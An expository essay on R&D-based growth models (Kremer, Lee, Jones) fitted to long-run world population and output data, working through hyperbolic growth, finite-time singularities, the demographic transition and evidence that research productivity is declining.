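# Fitting R&amp;D-based growth models to long-run economic history, and what the fits imply about future growth

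## What a long-run growth model has to explain

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It has lately grown by about 3% a year, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% for 2026, after 3.5% in 2025 (ABC News, 2026). At 3.1% a year, the world economy doubles in about 23 years. For most of history a doubling took centuries, and the earliest doublings anyone has tried to date took millennia. Economists interpret this contrast in two ways. Steady growth may be the normal state of a modern economy, which the world entered in a one-time shift around the Industrial Revolution, or it may be a pause in a much older tendency for growth to speed up as the economy gets larger.

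In R&D-based growth models, technology improves because people spend effort looking for ideas. Better technology raises output, and for most of history higher output supported more people, who found more ideas. This feedback loop makes growth accelerate. Since the economist Michael Kremer published a model of it in 1993, researchers have fitted such models to estimates of population and output going back thousands of years, and some of the fitted curves reach infinity within decades.

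### Growth history in rough figures

In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), the economist J. Bradford De Long estimated world output over time by multiplying estimates of population by estimates of income per person. The table below gives average growth rates calculated from the version of his figures that does not adjust for the value of new kinds of goods.

| Period | World output (% a year) | Population (% a year) | Output per person (% a year) |
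|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 1 to 1000 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1500 to 1800 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 1800 to 1900 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1900 to 1950 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1950 to 2000 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

In the same series, GWP took about 6,000 years to double from its level in 10,000 BCE, a little over a thousand years from its level in 1 CE, and under eighty years from its level in 1800. The doubling that began in 1950 took fifteen years, and doublings since then have taken about two decades each. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) puts GWP in 2019 at $74 trillion in 1990 dollars, twice its level in 2000.

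Most of these figures were never measured. De Long had estimates of income per person only from 1820 onward, and he inferred the earlier ones from how fast population was growing. The population figures are mostly educated guesses, and Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, judges every long-run series to be of surprisingly poor quality. So the second digit of any premodern rate in the table means very little. The overall rise in growth rates is much more certain. The research group AI Impacts, in *Historical economic growth trends*, found that growth rates in De Long's data span five orders of magnitude, and a twofold or threefold error in some ancient population would barely affect that range.

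Before about 1800, output grew slowly, and most of the growth went to supporting a larger population. The OECD Development Centre's *The World Economy*, which summarises the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison, estimates that income per person rose by only about 50% between 1000 and 1820, while population rose fourfold. Newberry puts typical population growth at roughly zero for hunter-gatherers, 0.1% a year for farming societies and 1% since industrialisation.

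Growth then accelerated. On Maddison's figures, income per person rose more than eightfold and population more than fivefold from 1820 to the end of the twentieth century. According to Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century.

Growth per person in the industrial countries has been fairly stable for about a century instead of continuing to rise, as Roodman points out. Economists call the richest of these countries the frontier, because they have to invent much of what poorer countries can adopt. The 4% growth of world output after 1950 is a poor guide to growth at the frontier, since part of it came from countries such as China catching up, which can't continue indefinitely.

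Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. UN DESA's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects that the world's population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick project an earlier, lower peak of 9 billion in 2056 and think that world fertility may drop below the replacement level in 2026, according to a Chinese news report on their paper, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

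A model with one constant growth rate cannot produce this history. If output had grown 3% a year to reach $74 trillion in 2019, it would have been just $1.6 billion in the 1650s, which is Roodman's estimate for 10,000 BCE. A model in which growth always accelerates can match the long-run rise in output, but it needs another mechanism to explain the last hundred years of growth at the frontier.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

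Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time, while superexponential growth has a rising percentage rate. An invented economy shows how far the two can diverge. Its output starts at 1 and takes 800 years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The last column shows an exponential economy with the same first doubling.

| Output | Years taken by the latest doubling | Years since the start | Growth rate on reaching this output (% a year) | Years an exponential economy needs |
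|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 2 | 800 | 800 | 0.125 | 800 |
| 4 | 400 | 1,200 | 0.25 | 1,600 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,400 | 0.5 | 2,400 |
| 16 | 100 | 1,500 | 1 | 3,200 |
| 32 | 50 | 1,550 | 2 | 4,000 |
| 64 | 25 | 1,575 | 4 | 4,800 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 1,598.4 | 64 | 8,000 |

Each doubling takes half of the time that is left, so the third column never reaches 1,600. After the first doubling 800 of the 1,600 years remain, after the second 400, and after the third 200. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit in before year 1,600, and output passes every finite level by that date. In symbols, 800 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1,600. The sum is finite whenever the ratio of each doubling time to the last is fixed and below one. If each doubling took 90% as long as the last, for example, the sum would be ten times the first doubling time. In exponential growth every doubling takes equally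 long, so the sum grows without limit. It also grows without limit if the doublings shorten too slowly, as when they take 800 years, then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of that, and so on.

Most of the fits in this literature rest on one equation that covers both cases. Write y for the level of output or population:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here s is a positive constant that scales the growth rate, and B is the scale effect, the power to which the level is raised. If B is zero, growth does not depend on the size of the economy and is exponential at the rate s. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster in percentage terms, and growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling of y then multiplies the growth rate by 2^B and shortens the next doubling by the same factor. The invented economy has B = 1, so its growth rate doubles from row to row. If B is negative, growth slows as the economy gets larger. Biologists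 find a similar slowdown in animal populations limited by a fixed food supply, and Kremer uses the comparison to show how unusual the human record is.

Solving the equation takes one trick, which is to follow y^(−B) instead of y. When B is above zero, y^(−B) falls by the same amount, B × s, every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line hits zero at a definite date, and when y^(−B) is zero, y is infinite. With y₀ for the starting level and g₀ = s × y₀^B for the starting growth rate, the solution is

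y(t) = y₀ × (1 − B × g₀ × t)^(−1/B)

The bracket reaches zero, and the curve reaches infinity, after

T = 1 / (B × g₀) years.

That date is the finite-time singularity. The invented economy starts with growth of 0.0625% a year and B = 1, so T = 1/0.000625 = 1,600 years, which matches the table.

The formula can check published projections. AI Impacts infers from De Long's data that B is between 0.5 and 0.75, and says that an economy on that trend growing at 1% a year would reach infinity in about 200 years. The formula gives 1/(0.5 × 0.01) = 200 years for B = 0.5 and 133 years for B = 0.75. The date is sensitive to the size of the scale effect. At 3% growth, halving B from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the wait from 67 years to 133.

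The formula requires the growth rate on the fitted curve, which can differ considerably from the latest measured rate. AI Impacts notes that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-run trend. Putting today's measured 3% into the formula assumes that the economy rejoins a hyperbolic path from its current level and growth rate. Reading the date off the fitted curve gives an earlier answer, because it also assumes that the economy catches up with the long-run trend.

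No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the singularity is not an ordinary forecast. (Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues did publish a forecast of one for world population in 1960, tongue in cheek, and dated it to 13 November 2026.) Roodman treats an infinity as a sign that the model loses accuracy beyond some range, where a factor it omits begins to matter. One such factor is the time people need to adopt an invention, since in the equation every improvement feeds back at once. This delay rules out infinite output but still allows very fast growth, and the equation cannot be used to determine where the curve stops being a usable guide.

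### Ideas, people and income

The usual explanation for why a larger economy should grow faster starts from nonrivalry, the property that one person's use of an idea leaves it available to everyone else. A drill bit or a field is rival, because while one person works with it, others mostly cannot. Roodman borrows Thomas Jefferson's comparison of an idea to a flame, which lights a second candle without dimming the first. Inventing a new crop rotation takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers use it or a billion, so the same discovery is worth more in a larger world. Nonrivalry also lets output rise more than in proportion to inputs. Doubling the workers, machines and other physical inputs should double output, and doubling the stock of technology too can double it again.

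The idea production function is the equation for how fast technology improves. With A for the level of technology and L for research effort, it is

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda; Kremer writes it as psi) measures how strongly the output of ideas responds to effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. Duplicated work pushes λ below one, while closer contact and finer specialisation, of the kind that cities allow, push it above. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing technology helps or hinders further discovery. At φ = 1, a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate. At φ = 0, the same researchers add the same absolute amount every year, so by the time technology has doubled, its growth rate has halved. Any φ below one has this drag in some degree. That is the sense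 in which ideas get harder to find, and it holds even where old ideas still help people to find new ones.

Research effort depends on population, and for most of history population depended on technology. In a Malthusian regime, extra output leads to more people and leaves income per person roughly unchanged. This requires two assumptions. The first is that land is limited, so each additional worker adds less output than the last and a larger population lowers income per person. The second is that population grows when income is above some level and shrinks when it is below. A better plough, for example, makes a village richer for a while, but then more children survive, land becomes scarcer, and income falls back to its earlier level. Kremer notes that this level need not be bare survival and can differ between countries with their incentives for having children. Because population roughly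 tracks technology in this regime, Kremer could test a theory of technological change using population data. He combines the regime with an idea production function and derives that population growth rises with population.

The demographic transition is the shift after which richer societies have fewer children, so higher output no longer leads to a larger population. Kremer explains it as a result of the acceleration itself. Population can grow only so fast, so once technology outpaces it, income per person starts to rise, and at high incomes people choose smaller families. He cites several reasons proposed by other economists: parents' time becomes more valuable, women's earnings rise relative to men's, education spreads, and money passes between generations differently. Falling fertility breaks the feedback loop in which new ideas support more people, who then produce more ideas. AI Impacts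 suspects that this could mean a profound slowdown if the past acceleration came from the number of people rather than the size of the economy, though it allows that machines able to substitute for human labour would change the population constraint.

### The steps of a fit

To draw conclusions about future growth from these pieces, a researcher first chooses a model, which specifies what produces ideas and whether output feeds back into idea production. The researcher then decides whether to use population or GWP, what date to start from, and whose estimates to use. The next step is to estimate the parameters, usually B and s, with a margin of error that should reflect how uncertain the ancient figures are. A good fit does not settle much by itself, since a smooth hyperbola and a few separate bursts of growth can pass through nearly the same scattered points, so the researcher also has to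 test the model against rival accounts of the same history. The researcher then projects the fitted curve past the last observation, using the record of earlier projections as some guide to how far to trust the new one. Finally, the researcher has to judge whether the forces that drove the old pattern still operate or could return, and what present-day evidence would show it.

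## Deriving accelerating growth from people and ideas

A growth model fitted to long-run history needs a rule for how many ideas people find and a rule for how many people those ideas support. Kremer took both from earlier writers, whose reasons for them still matter when judging his equations.

### More people, more inventors

William Petty argued in 1682 that an ingenious and curious man is easier to find among four million people than among four hundred. Julian Simon (1996), in *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, quotes him as an early source for the idea that a larger population invents more. Kuznets (1960), in *Population Change and Aggregate Output*, made the argument by assuming fixed proportions. As an illustration, he supposed that one person in 2,000 is a genius and one in ten is distinctly better than average at finding new facts and principles. If the added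 people get the same schooling and equipment as everyone else, doubling the population doubles both groups.

Kuznets thought that twice as many inventors would probably find more than twice as much. Discoveries in chemistry help physicists, and discoveries in both fields help physiologists, so a larger group that covers more fields gets more out of each discovery. He also cited the benefits of close intellectual contact in large cities. In terms of the idea production function, he expected λ to be above one. He called the argument "venturesome", partly because it implies that a smaller population could not make up the difference by training its members more intensively.

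Simon counted people other than scientists and engineers as inventors, such as a shipper who discovers that garbage cans make good cheap containers and a supermarket clerk who finds a quicker way to wrap meat. Invention has to be defined this broadly in a model of the distant past, because no one was employed in research for most of the period and the only available measure of research effort is the number of people alive.

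Population might also speed up technological change by creating a need for it. In *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth*, Boserup (1965) argued that improvements in farming come largely from within farming communities, under pressure from their own growing numbers. *Provisioning an Early City* summarizes her theory as saying that when land becomes scarce, farmers work longer hours, put more into the soil, shorten fallow periods and adopt better tools. Many of these methods are already known but become worth the trouble only when land is scarce. In *Ester Boserup's Legacy on Sustainability*, Fischer-Kowalski, Reenberg and colleagues (2014) add that some of the innovations she described require a certain population density to work.

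In Kenya's Machakos and Makueni districts, an often-cited case, population rose sixfold between 1930 and 1990 while the value of farm output per person rose nearly fourfold, according to Mortimore's *Technological Change and Population Growth*. But farmers there also gained access to coffee markets and fast-growing cities, and Mortimore considers density necessary but not sufficient for this kind of growth. The studies of small farms elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa reviewed in *Provisioning an Early City* generally find that higher density brings more fertiliser use but also smaller farms and less income per farm.

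Kremer sided with Kuznets and Simon. He argued that if scarcity drives invention, rising incomes should have weakened the effort to invent, but income and the pace of technological change rose together over most of history. Explaining invention by the number of potential inventors avoids this problem.

### The simple model

Output in Kremer's simple model depends on technology, people and land:

Y = A × p^α

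Y is output, A is technology, p is population, and α (alpha) is a number between zero and one. Land is also an input, but its quantity never changes, so Kremer sets it to one and it drops out of the equation. Doubling A doubles output. Doubling p less than doubles output, because twice as many people work the same land. With α = 2/3, doubling p raises output by 59%, so income per person falls by about a fifth.

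The importance of land in production is measured by 1 − α, which in a competitive economy equals the share of output that landowners receive. Kremer calls one-third a generous estimate of this share, since landlords in sharecropping contracts usually take less than half the crop, and even in very poor economies some people work outside farming, processing food, making clothes and building houses.

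Write w for income per person. Dividing output by population gives

w = A × p^(α−1)

In the Malthusian regime, population is steady at one level of income, called m here. The simple model also assumes that population adjusts at once, so income is always exactly m. Setting w equal to m and solving for population gives

p = (A / m)^(1/(1−α))

With α = 2/3 the exponent is 3, so a doubling of technology supports eight times as many people. Because m is constant, the same exponent links the two growth rates:

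growth rate of p = growth rate of A / (1 − α)

Assuming that population adjusts instantly is less drastic than it sounds, because a population growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, while for most of history technology took many centuries to double. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, makes the same assumption in an extension of the model and regards it as mild over such long spans. The assumption does imply that a plague that killed half the population but left technology intact would have no lasting effect, because the population would recover immediately. But a change in climate that made land less productive would do lasting damage. Collins points out that it would reduce the population and therefore the supply of ideas, and growth would resume at roughly the pace it had when the population was last that small.

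The remaining equation is for technology:

growth rate of A = δ × p

Here δ is research productivity per person. The equation is the idea production function with λ = 1 and φ = 1. Each person's chance of inventing something therefore does not depend on the size of the population, and existing technology helps people find ideas as much as it helps them produce goods. The equation also treats the world as one pool of ideas and holds δ constant throughout the data.

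A constant δ is hard to defend over the million years that Kremer covers. He starts with *Homo erectus* because that species made tools, but as Collins notes, the human brain has grown from about 900 to 1,350 cubic centimetres since then. Collins and two co-authors built a model in which inventiveness evolves, and useful mutations arise more often in larger populations. Population growth then depends on both the number of people and how inventive they are. By the time population takes off in the model, further evolution adds almost nothing to the acceleration, so assuming a constant δ is a problem mostly for the oldest observations.

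Substituting the technology equation into the link between the two growth rates gives Kremer's central result:

growth rate of p = (δ / (1 − α)) × p

In Kremer's model, the population growth rate is proportional to population, which corresponds to a scale effect, B, of one in the general growth equation. Suppose 100 million people improve technology by 0.02% a year. With α = 2/3, population then grows by 0.06% a year. With a billion people, technology grows by 0.2% a year and population by 0.6%. Starting from 100 million, population would reach infinity in 1/0.0006, or about 1,670 years. Kremer acknowledges this in a footnote and relies on the demographic transition to prevent it. In his regressions, the growth rate was roughly proportional to population until growth levelled off in recent decades.

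The technology equation has no term for lost knowledge. Kremer notes that with one, a small population could get trapped in stagnation or die out, though he thinks this matters little for the world as a whole. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) simulates an economy in which technology, physical capital, education and population all decay unless people renew them. A small difference in starting levels can determine whether this economy eventually grows. If every input except population starts at 0.03117, the economy stagnates for a long time and then explodes, but if they start at 0.03107, it never escapes poverty.

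### Lee's acceleration without a singularity

Kremer's model is close to the one the economist and demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988. *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* credits Lee with the first dynamic model to combine Malthus's feedback from population to scarcity with Boserup's feedback from population to technology. *On Induced Economic Change In Precapitalist Societies* (Pryor and Maurer 1982) had already combined the two ideas in a growth model. In that model, people respond to diminishing returns by working harder as well as by having fewer or more children.

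Lee's model accelerates but never reaches infinity, and the reason is the form of his equations. Roodman writes them out: the growth rates of population and technology depend on the logarithms of the two levels, and not on the levels raised to a power. A version with one variable shows the difference:

growth rate of p = b × ln p + c

Here b and c are constants. Each doubling of population adds the same amount to the growth rate, whereas in Kremer's simple model it doubles the growth rate. If growth starts at 0.1% a year and each doubling adds 0.1 percentage points, growth reaches 1.1% after ten doublings. Under Kremer's rule, it would pass 100% after the same ten doublings. The doubling times in the logarithmic version shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which is too slow for a singularity. Population follows a double exponential, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially.

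Whether a fitted curve ends in a singularity can thus depend on a choice of functional form that has little to do with economics. In both forms, more people produce faster progress. Kremer's has the advantage of following from a standard production function, and the long record gives some reason to prefer it to the one-variable logarithmic rule. In Kremer's data, population grew 0.0045% a year in 10,000 BCE, when there were 4 million people, and 2% a year in 1960, when there were 3 billion. A logarithmic rule that passes through both points predicts growth of about 1% a year at 100 million people, but the recorded rate at that size, around 500 BCE, is 0.14%. This comparison does not refute Lee's own model, which has two variables and can fit a wider range of curves.

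Kremer and Roodman also interpret Lee's technology equation differently. Kremer reads it as Boserup's argument that population pressure drives invention, while Roodman reads it as Kuznets's argument that more people have more ideas. The equation requires only that technology grow faster when population is larger, so it is consistent with both arguments.

### When ideas get harder to find

The economist Charles Jones objected that φ = 1 is an arbitrary choice, and one that conflicts with the steady or declining productivity growth of the postwar decades. Kremer therefore generalised the technology equation, letting λ and φ take other values:

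growth rate of A = δ × p^λ × A^(φ−1)

The Malthusian condition still ties technology to population, since A = m × p^(1−α). Substituting this for A, and dividing by 1 − α as before, gives

growth rate of p = constant × p^(λ − (1−φ)(1−α))

The exponent is the scale effect:

B = λ − (1 − φ)(1 − α)

Research output rises with population to the power λ. But the population is larger only because technology is better, and when φ is below one, better technology makes further percentage gains harder. This difficulty is weighted by only 1 − α because technology rises much less than population does.

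If φ = 0, each inventor adds a fixed absolute amount to technology. With λ = 1 and α = 2/3 as before, population rises eightfold when technology doubles. Eight times as many people then make eight times as much absolute progress each year. Because technology is twice as high, each person contributes half as much to its growth rate as before, so the growth rate quadruples. This matches the formula, since B is 2/3 and 8^(2/3) = 4.

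The lowest φ that still allows growth to accelerate depends heavily on land's share. With λ = 1 and a land share of one-third, B is positive as long as φ is above −2. Kremer also derives a version with physical capital, which people accumulate until its return matches their discount rate. Land's share then replaces 1 − α in the formula for B. If that share is one-tenth, B is 0.9 when φ = 0, and growth accelerates as long as φ is above −9.

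This range matters because some modern estimates of φ are very low. Using American data for 1930 to 2015 and adapting the methods of Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, Roodman obtains a φ of about −3. With a land share of one-tenth, the scale effect is still positive, at 0.6, but with a share of one-third it is −1/3, and growth would slow as population rose. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore cannot refute the accelerating model without an estimate of how tightly land limits production. It is also unclear whether a φ estimated from modern American data applies to ancient farmers.

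### Separating λ from φ

Population data can reveal B, but many combinations of λ and φ produce the same B. If population growth is proportional to population, so that B = 1, and α = 2/3, then the formula requires

λ = 1 + (1 − φ)/3

Every pair on this line fits the population record equally well.

| φ | λ | Effect of doubling technology on its own growth rate, with population fixed |
|---|---|---|
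| 4 | 0 | Rises eightfold |
| 1 | 1 | No change |
| 2/5 | 6/5 | Falls by a third |
| 0 | 4/3 | Halves |
| −1 | 5/3 | Falls by three-quarters |

The pair in the top row is the most problematic for Kremer's argument. With λ = 0, population has no effect on technology. Technology accelerates because each advance makes the next one easier, and population grows as technology improves. This would produce the same population history as a world in which people drive technological progress.

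Kremer rules it out with modern data. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, and with φ = 4 its growth rate should have risen eightfold, which it plainly did not. The argument extends to any φ above one. If population is constant, the yearly change in technology's growth rate is

(φ − 1) × (growth rate of A)²

When φ is above one, this is positive and gets larger as growth speeds up, so each century should add more to the growth rate than the last. Growth in income per person rose by 1.5 percentage points in the nineteenth century, to 2% a year, so it should have risen by more than 1.5 points in the twentieth, to over 3.5%, but it did not. Kremer concludes that φ is at most one. From the line above, λ must then be at least one, so research output rises at least in proportion to population.

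All of this evidence comes from the last two centuries. Kremer admits that φ could have been about four until recently and then dropped below one. He finds this less plausible than a model in which research needs people, since the shift from tinkering to systematic science should have made one discovery more likely to lead to another, not less. His judgement is reasonable, but the time series cannot confirm it. His comparison of regions that had no contact with one another is separate evidence that population matters.

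To find actual values for λ and φ, Kremer adds one more equation, following a suggestion from the economist Robert Lucas. He assumes that modern rich economies are in the steady state that Jones derived, in which technology grows at λ × n / (1 − φ) when population grows at the constant rate n. He takes technology growth to be 2% a year and population growth to be 1%. The calculation is then short:

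- The modern steady state gives 2 = λ / (1 − φ), so λ = 2(1 − φ).
- The population history gives λ = 1 + (1 − φ)/3.
- Setting the two equal gives (5/3)(1 − φ) = 1, so 1 − φ = 3/5.

Hence φ = 2/5 and λ = 6/5. These values imply that ideas get harder to find, but that doubling the population would more than double the number of new ideas.

These values depend on the inputs. Kremer uses population growth in the economies with high research productivity. World population grew by nearly 2% a year over the postwar decades. If that is the right rate for a world that shares its ideas, the same calculation gives φ = −1/2 and λ = 3/2. Changing the land share matters less. With a land share of one-tenth and Kremer's growth rates, φ is 0.47 and λ is 1.05.

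Direct studies of research point to a lower λ. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of this work, cites two meta-analyses by Neves and Sequeira. The meta-analyses find weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas, which suggests a φ a little below one, and fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs, which suggests a λ well below one. If φ is at most one, B cannot exceed λ. A λ of 0.5 would still allow growth to accelerate, but with a scale effect of at most 0.5, half of what the population record seems to require.

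The two kinds of evidence measure different things. Modern studies typically compare research spending or the number of full-time researchers with patents or productivity. If a firm doubles its laboratory staff in a few years, many of the new researchers may duplicate others' work. When a whole population doubles over centuries, it can also build cities and support new trades. Kuznets's reasons for a λ above one apply to that slower process, but they are not measurements, so the high λ rests mostly on the model Kremer used to infer it.

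### Populous countries with few inventions

An obvious objection to the claim that more people produce more ideas is that populous countries are often not inventive. Belgium is richer than the more populous Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), and China and India did not lead the world in technology.

Kremer argues that Belgium is rich because its skills and institutions allow it to use technology that was mostly invented elsewhere. Although it has fewer people than Zaire, it can draw on the ideas of at least as many people as Zaire can. As long as ideas eventually spread across borders, however slowly, the model does not imply that a more populous country will grow faster than its neighbours. Kuznets had made a similar point in 1960, arguing that the returns to research should include the extra output it makes possible abroad.

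This does not explain why research itself was so unproductive in some large countries. Here Kremer brings in income. Poor people may have less chance to invent, and extra people can make a country poorer by crowding its land. Let each person's research productivity be proportional to w^ε, where ε (epsilon) measures how strongly it responds to income. With technology held fixed, w is proportional to p^(α−1), so total research output is proportional to

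p^(1 − (1−α)ε)

With α = 2/3, adding people reduces total research only if ε is above 3, that is, if a person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. In an economy with capital, where labour receives 60% of output, capital 30% and land 10%, that chance would have to rise faster than the seventh power of income.

The long-run result holds even if ε is high. The calculation above concerns people who arrive for some outside reason, such as a policy that encourages births, and who lower income because technology has not changed. In the Malthusian model, population grows because technology has improved, and income stays at m. Research productivity per person therefore stays constant, and total research rises with population. So crowded countries could invent less than others at any one date, even if invention worldwide rose with population over time.

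Simon thought China and India had not grown rich earlier partly because of poverty, which limits how many people a country can educate, but more because of their institutions. He followed David Hume, who thought that Europe's many competing states restrained their rulers and left people freer to learn and invent than a single large empire did. Kremer accepts that institutions can outweigh population in comparisons between countries or over short periods. For his model to hold, institutional differences must average out over the very long run and be unrelated to population. The second condition would fail if large populations tended to produce large empires and, as Hume believed, empires discouraged invention.

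These replies defend the model but make it harder to test. If ideas spread and research productivity varies with income and institutions, ordinary comparisons between countries provide little evidence for or against it.

### How the acceleration ends

The simple model cannot explain rising incomes or falling population growth, since it fixes income at m and lets population grow without limit. Kremer's full model drops the assumption that population adjusts instantly, and instead has it grow at a rate n(w) that depends on income w. At very low incomes n(w) is negative because many people die, and at w = m it is zero. It then rises to a peak at income w* (Kremer's y*) and falls beyond that, as richer families have fewer children.

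Income per person rises when technology improves faster than population growth dilutes it:

growth rate of w = growth rate of A − (1 − α) × n(w)

Suppose, in an invented example with λ = φ = 1 and α = 2/3, that technology grows by 0.2% a year for every billion people, and that population can grow by at most 2% a year. With one billion people, population has to grow by 0.6% a year to keep income per person steady. With two billion, it has to grow by 1.2% a year, and it grows that fast only when income per person is higher. Income per person must therefore rise slowly as population rises, though most of the gains still go to supporting more people.

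At 3.3 billion people, population must grow by 2% a year to hold income constant, and that is the fastest it can grow. Above that population, income rises. With five billion people, technology grows by 1% a year and population growth of 2% cancels only two-thirds of a percentage point, so income grows by at least a third of a percent a year. Once income passes w*, population growth declines and cancels less of the gain. If it falls to 1%, income grows by two-thirds of a percent a year at the same population. Faster technological growth and slower population growth then both raise income growth.

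Kremer could not solve the general version of this model with algebra, so he used a phase diagram, a map that shows which way an economy moves from any starting point. Population runs along the horizontal axis and income along the vertical one. A horizontal line at w = m marks where population is constant. A curve above it, which starts from the same point on the vertical axis, marks where income is constant. The two lines divide the map into three regions:

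- Above the curve, income is high for the size of the population. Population grows faster than technology can support, and income falls until the economy crosses the curve.
- Below the horizontal line, people are too poor to maintain their numbers. Population shrinks and income rises until the economy crosses the line.
- Between the two, population and income both rise, and the economy never leaves.

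If φ is at most one and B is positive, an economy ends up in the middle region wherever it starts. There its income must eventually reach w*. If income settled at a lower level above m, population would keep growing, a growing number of people would keep improving technology, and income would have to rise. The demographic transition thus follows from the same feedback that caused the acceleration. The simple model works for early history and fails later because population responds to income at a fixed speed, while technology keeps accelerating until population falls behind.

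Kremer assumes that population growth falls at high incomes, based on earlier theories and surveys of fertility. He derives only that incomes will get that high. He describes the model's match with recent history as qualitative and leaves a quantitative model of the demographic transition to later research. The full model also omits exhaustible resources and any upper limit on technology.

What happens after the transition depends on φ and on population growth at very high incomes. If φ = 1 and population growth fades to zero quickly enough, population levels off and technology keeps growing at a constant rate. If φ = 1 and population growth stays positive, technology accelerates without limit. With φ below one, constant population growth at rate n leads to steady growth in income per person of

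B × n / (1 − φ)

With Kremer's values and population growing by 1% a year, this rate is about 1.7% a year, and it falls to zero if population stops growing. If deaths outnumber births at high incomes, population in the model eventually approaches zero whatever the value of φ. The United Nations projects a slow population decline after the 2080s, which makes this last case more relevant than it was in 1993.

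## Accounting for steady growth in the modern era

Income per person at the economic frontier has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century. In the United States, according to Roodman, it has averaged 1.7% a year since 1820. Kremer's simple model cannot explain such steady growth. In the model, technology grows at a rate proportional to population. World population more than tripled between 1900 and 1990, so the growth rate of technology should have more than tripled too. Even with the fall in fertility, population is larger than ever, so the model still predicts faster technological growth than at any time in the past.

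### Growth that depends on growing research

Charles Jones offered a solution in 1995 by dropping the assumption that φ equals one. Dividing the idea production function by the level of technology gives

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^(1−φ)

More research effort raises the growth rate. When φ is below one, a higher level of technology lowers it. The growth rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If research effort grows at rate n and technology at rate g, the top grows at λ × n and the bottom at (1 − φ) × g. Setting the two equal gives

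g = λ × n / (1 − φ)

In semi-endogenous growth models, growth comes from research but lasts only as long as research effort keeps growing. Income per person grows somewhat more slowly than technology if population growth also leaves less land per person.

If λ = 1, φ = 1/2 and research effort grows by 1% a year, the formula gives technological growth of 2% a year. If technology is instead growing by 4%, the denominator of the fraction grows by 2% a year and the numerator by only 1%. The growth rate therefore initially falls by about a hundredth of its value each year, from 4% to 3.96% in the first year, and gradually approaches 2%. If technology starts out growing by 1%, its growth rate climbs toward 2% but takes 110 years to reach 1.5%. Because adjustment is so slow, a century of nearly constant growth could be part of a long transition.

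A one-time increase in the number of researchers also raises growth only temporarily, unlike in Kremer's simple model. If the number doubles once and then resumes its old growth rate, technological growth jumps from 2% to 4% and slowly returns to 2%. Technology ends up four times as high as it would have been. With φ = 1, the same doubling would have raised the growth rate permanently.

The equation can cover both the ancient acceleration and modern steady growth because n has a different source in each period. In the Malthusian regime, better technology supports more people, so n rises as technology improves. After the demographic transition, n no longer rises with output, and growth levels off. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, count this in the theory's favour. They add that the theory predicts long-run growth of the same order as the fastest population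 growth, about 3% a year, which fits the record. That prediction is loose, though, because the ratio λ/(1 − φ) can make growth several times faster or slower than n.

### Evidence that research has become less productive

To estimate how far φ lies below one, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) divides the growth rate of productivity by the number of researchers. This ratio, which the paper calls research productivity, would stay constant if λ and φ were both one.

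For the United States as a whole, Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured the output of research by growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined quantity of labour, capital and other inputs. They measured research effort by spending on R&D and other intellectual products, divided by the wages of highly educated workers. In the 2017 working-paper version, they report that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity, the ratio of research output to effort, has fallen 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. Most of the fall reflects the increase in effort, which did not speed up growth, while slower growth in total factor productivity accounts for less than a factor of two.

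National totals could mislead if the additional researchers had spread out over more kinds of products, because each product might then have as many researchers as before and improve just as quickly. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at particular technologies. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, but doing so now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year for the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, and by a similar amount for progress against cancer and heart disease. Among publicly traded firms, it fell by an average of about 10% a year, and it declined in more than 85% of the sample.

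These figures count an idea as a percentage improvement, so a team that adds the same number of bushels to crop yields every year becomes less productive by this measure. Bloom and his co-authors acknowledge that their question is really whether exponential growth has become harder to achieve.

*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) converts the results into parameters of the idea production function. If λ is 1, φ is about −2, and if λ is 3/4, φ is about −1. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, research effort growing by 4.3% a year supports technological growth of 1.4% a year. If research effort grew only as fast as a population growing by 1% a year, technology would grow by 0.33% a year. On these numbers, most modern frontier growth has come from devoting a rising share of people and money to research. That share cannot rise forever, so growth would slow even if the population kept growing steadily.

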